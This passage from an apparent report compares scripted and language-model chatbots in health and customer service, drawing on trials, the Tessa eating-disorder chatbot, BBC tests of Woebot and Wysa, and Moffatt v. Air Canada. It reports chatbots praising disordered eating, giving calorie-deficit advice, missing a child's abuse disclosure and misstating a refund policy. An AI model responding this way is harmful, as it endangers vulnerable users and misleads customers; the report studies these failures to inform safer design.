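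All three versions used the same Rasa component to interpret messages. In the basic group, 32% of users complained that it misread typos and unexpected phrasing, as did 59% of the group with rewritten messages and 50% of the counselling group. Fluent replies may have led people to expect the chatbot to understand more than it did, though the trial can't establish that. Li and colleagues concede that a larger model might have done better. They also say that a trial of a chatbot able to answer any question would have been too dangerous to be approved, so their results apply only to a learned model used within a scripted chatbot.

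### Other comparisons

*Bloom* (2025) reports a four-week randomised study of an app that encourages physical activity. The 54 participants used the app either with or without a coach powered by a language model. The coach changed how people thought about exercise, but data from wearable devices showed no clear advantage in how much they did. The study tests the value of adding a language model, which is slightly different from replacing a script with one.

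Comparisons in mental health have had mixed results. *Designing an LLM-Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People with Depression* (2025) describes a 2024 comparison in which a language model delivered positive psychology exercises better than a chatbot that retrieved stored replies. The participants came from the general population, and the researchers still proposed a hybrid with rules because the language model was hard to control in complex conversations. In *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates technology for families, cites a comparison in which people who talked to ELIZA, the scripted program from 1966, improved more than users of a purpose-built AI chatbot. It takes this as a hint that any benefit may come from structured conversation.

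### Tessa before the change

The chatbot Tessa delivered Body Positive, a programme to prevent eating disorders in young women at risk. Researchers wrote the conversations, and the company X2AI, later Cass, ran the software. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) describe what happened when 2,409 people used this version in 2019 and 2020. The team reviewed transcripts with about 52,000 user messages.

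In many of the worst exchanges, Tessa gave a reply that was harmless in itself but wrong for what the user had just said. Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, and one answered that she had felt best when she was underweight and could see her bones. Tessa called it awesome that she could recognise a moment of confidence. Another user, asked to set a small goal for healthy eating, wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa told her to pat herself on the back. Experts had written the praise for the answers they expected, and no search for forbidden words would have flagged it.

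Other failures left users stuck:

- A user wrote that negative conversations about her body were "only hurting" her. A keyword set off the crisis module, which asked whether she had thought about taking her life. She said no, and the conversation went round in a loop until she gave up.
- A user suggested changing the subject as a way to avoid negative talk, and Tessa took this as a command to leave the exercise.
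- A user who declined a challenge with "No, sorry" received the reply for people who had accepted.
- A user who typed "STOP" kept getting messages because of a fault that the team had introduced while adding a reminder.

A model checker could have found some of these faults. In a state diagram, every possible answer to the question about healthy eating would lead to praise, which would break a rule that praise may follow only a suitable answer. But somebody has to think of that rule, and the team discovered the need for it by reading transcripts. They fixed the faults partly by adding a classifier that sorted answers into positive, negative and unsure, so a proof about the script would again not cover the classifier's errors. They also replaced much of the praise with neutral sentences. After 10 March 2020, they found only a few minor errors in another 26,305 lines of user comments, though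 they didn't measure whether users benefited.

Tessa praised a user who had just said she hated her appearance. In Chan and colleagues' account, this was a standard reply that followed very different answers, and this classifier was part of the solution, so the script alone was enough to cause the failure. But *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* cites the reply as evidence for its argument that Tessa was never truly rule-based because it used the classifier.

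### Tessa after the change

The events of 2023 involved different software. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023) reports that Cass had upgraded Tessa in 2022 with an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used generative AI to write new responses. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, was meanwhile closing its telephone helpline and promoting Tessa as a resource.

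In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, asked the chatbot Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon advised her to lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Such advice is common in dieting but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa offline within a day of receiving her screenshots.

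Cass and NEDA disagree about who had approved the change. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, told reporters that the upgrade was part of NEDA's contract. NEDA's chief executive replied that nobody had told the charity and that it would have refused. NEDA said in a statement to Cheddar, for *How chatbots are replacing humans on eating disorder help line*, that the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had helped lead the original team, said the team had written every response in advance because AI wasn't ready for these users.

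The source of the reply behind an earlier complaint is harder to trace. In October 2022, Tessa told the director of another eating disorders charity to choose healthy snacks over unhealthy ones such as crisps. Rauws says this reply was scripted, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it. A dated list of all stored replies, with the author of each, would have settled the dispute.

A proof about the original script would not have protected Maxwell, because NEDA's visitors were no longer using that software. A charity or pharmacy that relies on such a proof needs both a contract that forbids unannounced changes and a way to detect them, such as comparing each outgoing message with the approved list.

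### Missed disclosures of danger

The BBC's *Child advice chatbots fail to spot sexual abuse* describes 2018 tests of Woebot and Wysa, another mental health app. Both had ratings that made them available to children. When the BBC posed as a 12-year-old who was being forced to have sex, Woebot replied that this showed how much the user cared about connection, and Wysa answered that the user seemed to be doing well overall. Neither told the user to seek emergency help. When a user said they made themselves vomit, Wysa asked what they were looking forward to. The user answered "throwing up", and Wysa said it was nice to learn what made them happy.

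Both apps recognised messages about self-harm and directed users to emergency services. Their developers had prepared for that danger but not the others. Woebot's makers added the BBC's phrases to the software and introduced a minimum age of 18. Woebot's chief executive, Alison Darcy, described the app's format as "pre-scripted" and agreed that conversational AI couldn't adequately detect crises among children.

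Adding phrases covers only those phrases, and a classifier is limited by the definition it uses. In the later Woebot trial, the developers defined concerning language as a clear intent to harm oneself or others, or a reference to a recent act. On a plain reading, that definition still leaves out a user who reports abuse by someone else.

Learned models have shown a similar weakness. Common Sense Media (2025) found that general-purpose chatbots had become much better at responding to suicidal thoughts, which their makers had focused on, but still consistently missed warning signs of conditions such as eating disorders and psychosis.

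From January to April 2026, Common Sense Media tested five specialised mental health apps in more than 3,100 exchanges, and psychiatrists at Stanford reviewed the transcripts. Eight years after the BBC's test, the consumer version of Wysa received the worst rating, "Unacceptable". According to the online summary of the report, *AI Mental Health Apps*, the app celebrated eating disorder behaviours. Apps in this category use generative AI but can combine it with stored replies, so the rating doesn't show whether generated or stored replies failed.

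The two apps with good ratings relied on people. At Sonar, trained staff send every message, with AI suggesting replies. Alongside, which mixes rules with generated text, alerts school counsellors. When the testers simulated crises, a person contacted the child's guardian and the school within 15 minutes. But Alongside labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", so a counsellor might have overlooked it. All three apps that were still available did well on the equivalent of rule A, accurately answering questions such as "Are you real?"

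### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A wrong answer can cost someone money even when none of these dangers is present. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerns Jake Moffatt, a passenger in British Columbia whose grandmother died in November 2022. Air Canada's chatbot told him that travellers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown, but the page it linked to on the airline's website ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked two flights and applied for the refund within days, but didn't get it.

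Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this argument remarkable and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

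The case doesn't show whether scripted chatbots or learned models make more mistakes, because Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. An employee wrote that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, which is consistent with a stored reply but doesn't prove there was one. A proof that every reply came from an approved list would not have helped the airline if the mistake was on the list. A logical check of the list against the refund policy might have caught it.

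Moffatt lost money by acting on the answer. In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018) gave participants medical problems to put to Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant, assigned at random, and asked what they would do based on the answers. A reviewer who reads only transcripts can miss this kind of harm, since an incomplete answer may look harmless until someone relies on it.

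### Coverage, consistency and upkeep

A script's narrow coverage matters more for some tasks than for others. *A Chatbot to Meet Parents' Information Needs* describes a scripted chatbot that explains the results of newborn screening for sickle cell trait. Parents liked its menus, and some didn't know what to ask without them. In earlier work with a chatbot for genetic test results, few patients asked open questions. People in recovery from substance use wanted more from the scripted version of a chatbot called Suzy, including more direct information and referrals to helplines. *Development, Feasibility, Acceptability, and Usability of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered Chatbot (Suzy)* reports that adding a language model made it easier for them to schedule appointments and set goals. By the same reasoning, a script could handle order tracking for a pharmacy but would be inadequate for questions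 about combining medicines.

A scripted chatbot should be more consistent than a learned one, because the same input in the same state always gets the same reply unless the writer added random variation. But users rarely word a question the same way. *Do you understand the words that are comin outta my mouth?* cites an early study in which Siri, Google Now, Cortana and S Voice gave inconsistent and incomplete responses to questions about mental health, physical health and violence. Those assistants predate today's language models, so inconsistency is not limited to generated text. Sampling is another source of inconsistency in learned models, but neither the Woebot trial nor the diet trial measured how often answers to the same message differed.

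Users' enthusiasm doesn't reliably show which kind of chatbot is better. In *Self-initiated humour protocol*, several participants said they would have preferred a language model to the scripted chatbot they tested, because the scripted one couldn't hold an open conversation. The 19 people interviewed for *It happened to be the perfect thing* described joy and a sense of being deeply understood when they used generative AI for their mental health. But all of them had chosen to use it, and people who had given up on it would probably have described it less favorably. The survey in *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* found that respondents also liked a rule-based chatbot in public use, but they too were a selected group.

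Scripted and learned chatbots both need people to maintain them. Tessa's team spent up to 60 hours reading transcripts over six months, in addition to holding eight meetings and rewriting replies. Some repairs also required the company's engineers. Woebot's researchers had two people read every generated reply, and Li and colleagues had to retrain their counselling model during the trial. The owner of a language model doesn't have to write an answer to each question, but someone still has to read the model's replies. None of the three teams reports a total cost that would allow a fair comparison.

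### What a proof of the wording predicts

In most of the failures in the exchanges with Tessa, the reply did not fit the message before it. A proof about allowed wording covers only the replies, so it provides little information about some of these measures.

| Measure | What a proof about a script can settle | What only conversations with users reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which topics have a reply | What people ask, and in which words |
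| Wrong answers | Whether replies agree with a policy, if someone has formalised it | Whether people draw false conclusions from true replies |
| Harmful answers | That no reply contains a dose or other forbidden content | Whether a harmless sentence does damage after a particular message |
| Consistency | That the same input in the same state gets the same reply | Whether rewordings count as the same input |
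| Engagement | Nothing | How long people keep using the chatbot |
| Upkeep | Whether a changed script still obeys its rules | How often the script needs changing |

Guarantees for learned models cover even less of the table. VALID and BEAVER limit the probability of forbidden replies, which covers only part of the row on harmful answers.

A proof that a chatbot cannot give a certain reply is most useful when that reply would be harmful in any conversation. If the owner of Tessa's script had forbidden calorie targets in every reply and kept the software unchanged, Maxwell could not have received one, however she phrased her question. A trial of a few hundred people could not have given the same assurance.

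### Harms too rare for a trial

No serious adverse events occurred among 81 users of the generative Woebot, but the true rate could still be as high as 3.6% (at 95% confidence). A trial comparing two chatbots would need far more users, roughly 23,500 in each group, to distinguish a harm that affects one user in 1,000 from one that affects two in 1,000 (at 5% significance and 80% power). The 2,207 generated replies came from the same 81 people, and replies within one conversation depend on each other, so counting replies instead of users makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

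A small trial may not show how a chatbot handles a crisis. Tessa's crisis module activated nine times among 2,409 users, at least once in error. If nine different users triggered it, about three in four groups of 80 users would include none of them.

Trials also tend to exclude the people most at risk. Woebot's researchers turned away anyone with a suicide attempt in the past year or a current plan. Body Positive's controlled study excluded women who already had an eating disorder and referred them elsewhere, but NEDA later promoted the chatbot to people who were struggling with one. Ethics committees have good reason to insist on these exclusions, but they mean that trials test chatbots on a healthier group than the people who find them on a charity's website.

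*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* notes that few studies of scripted chatbots made safety a primary outcome, largely because researchers assumed that prewritten text could do little harm. This may be part of the reason so few injuries from scripted chatbots have been recorded. Chan and colleagues found Tessa's misplaced praise because seven people spent months reading the conversations.
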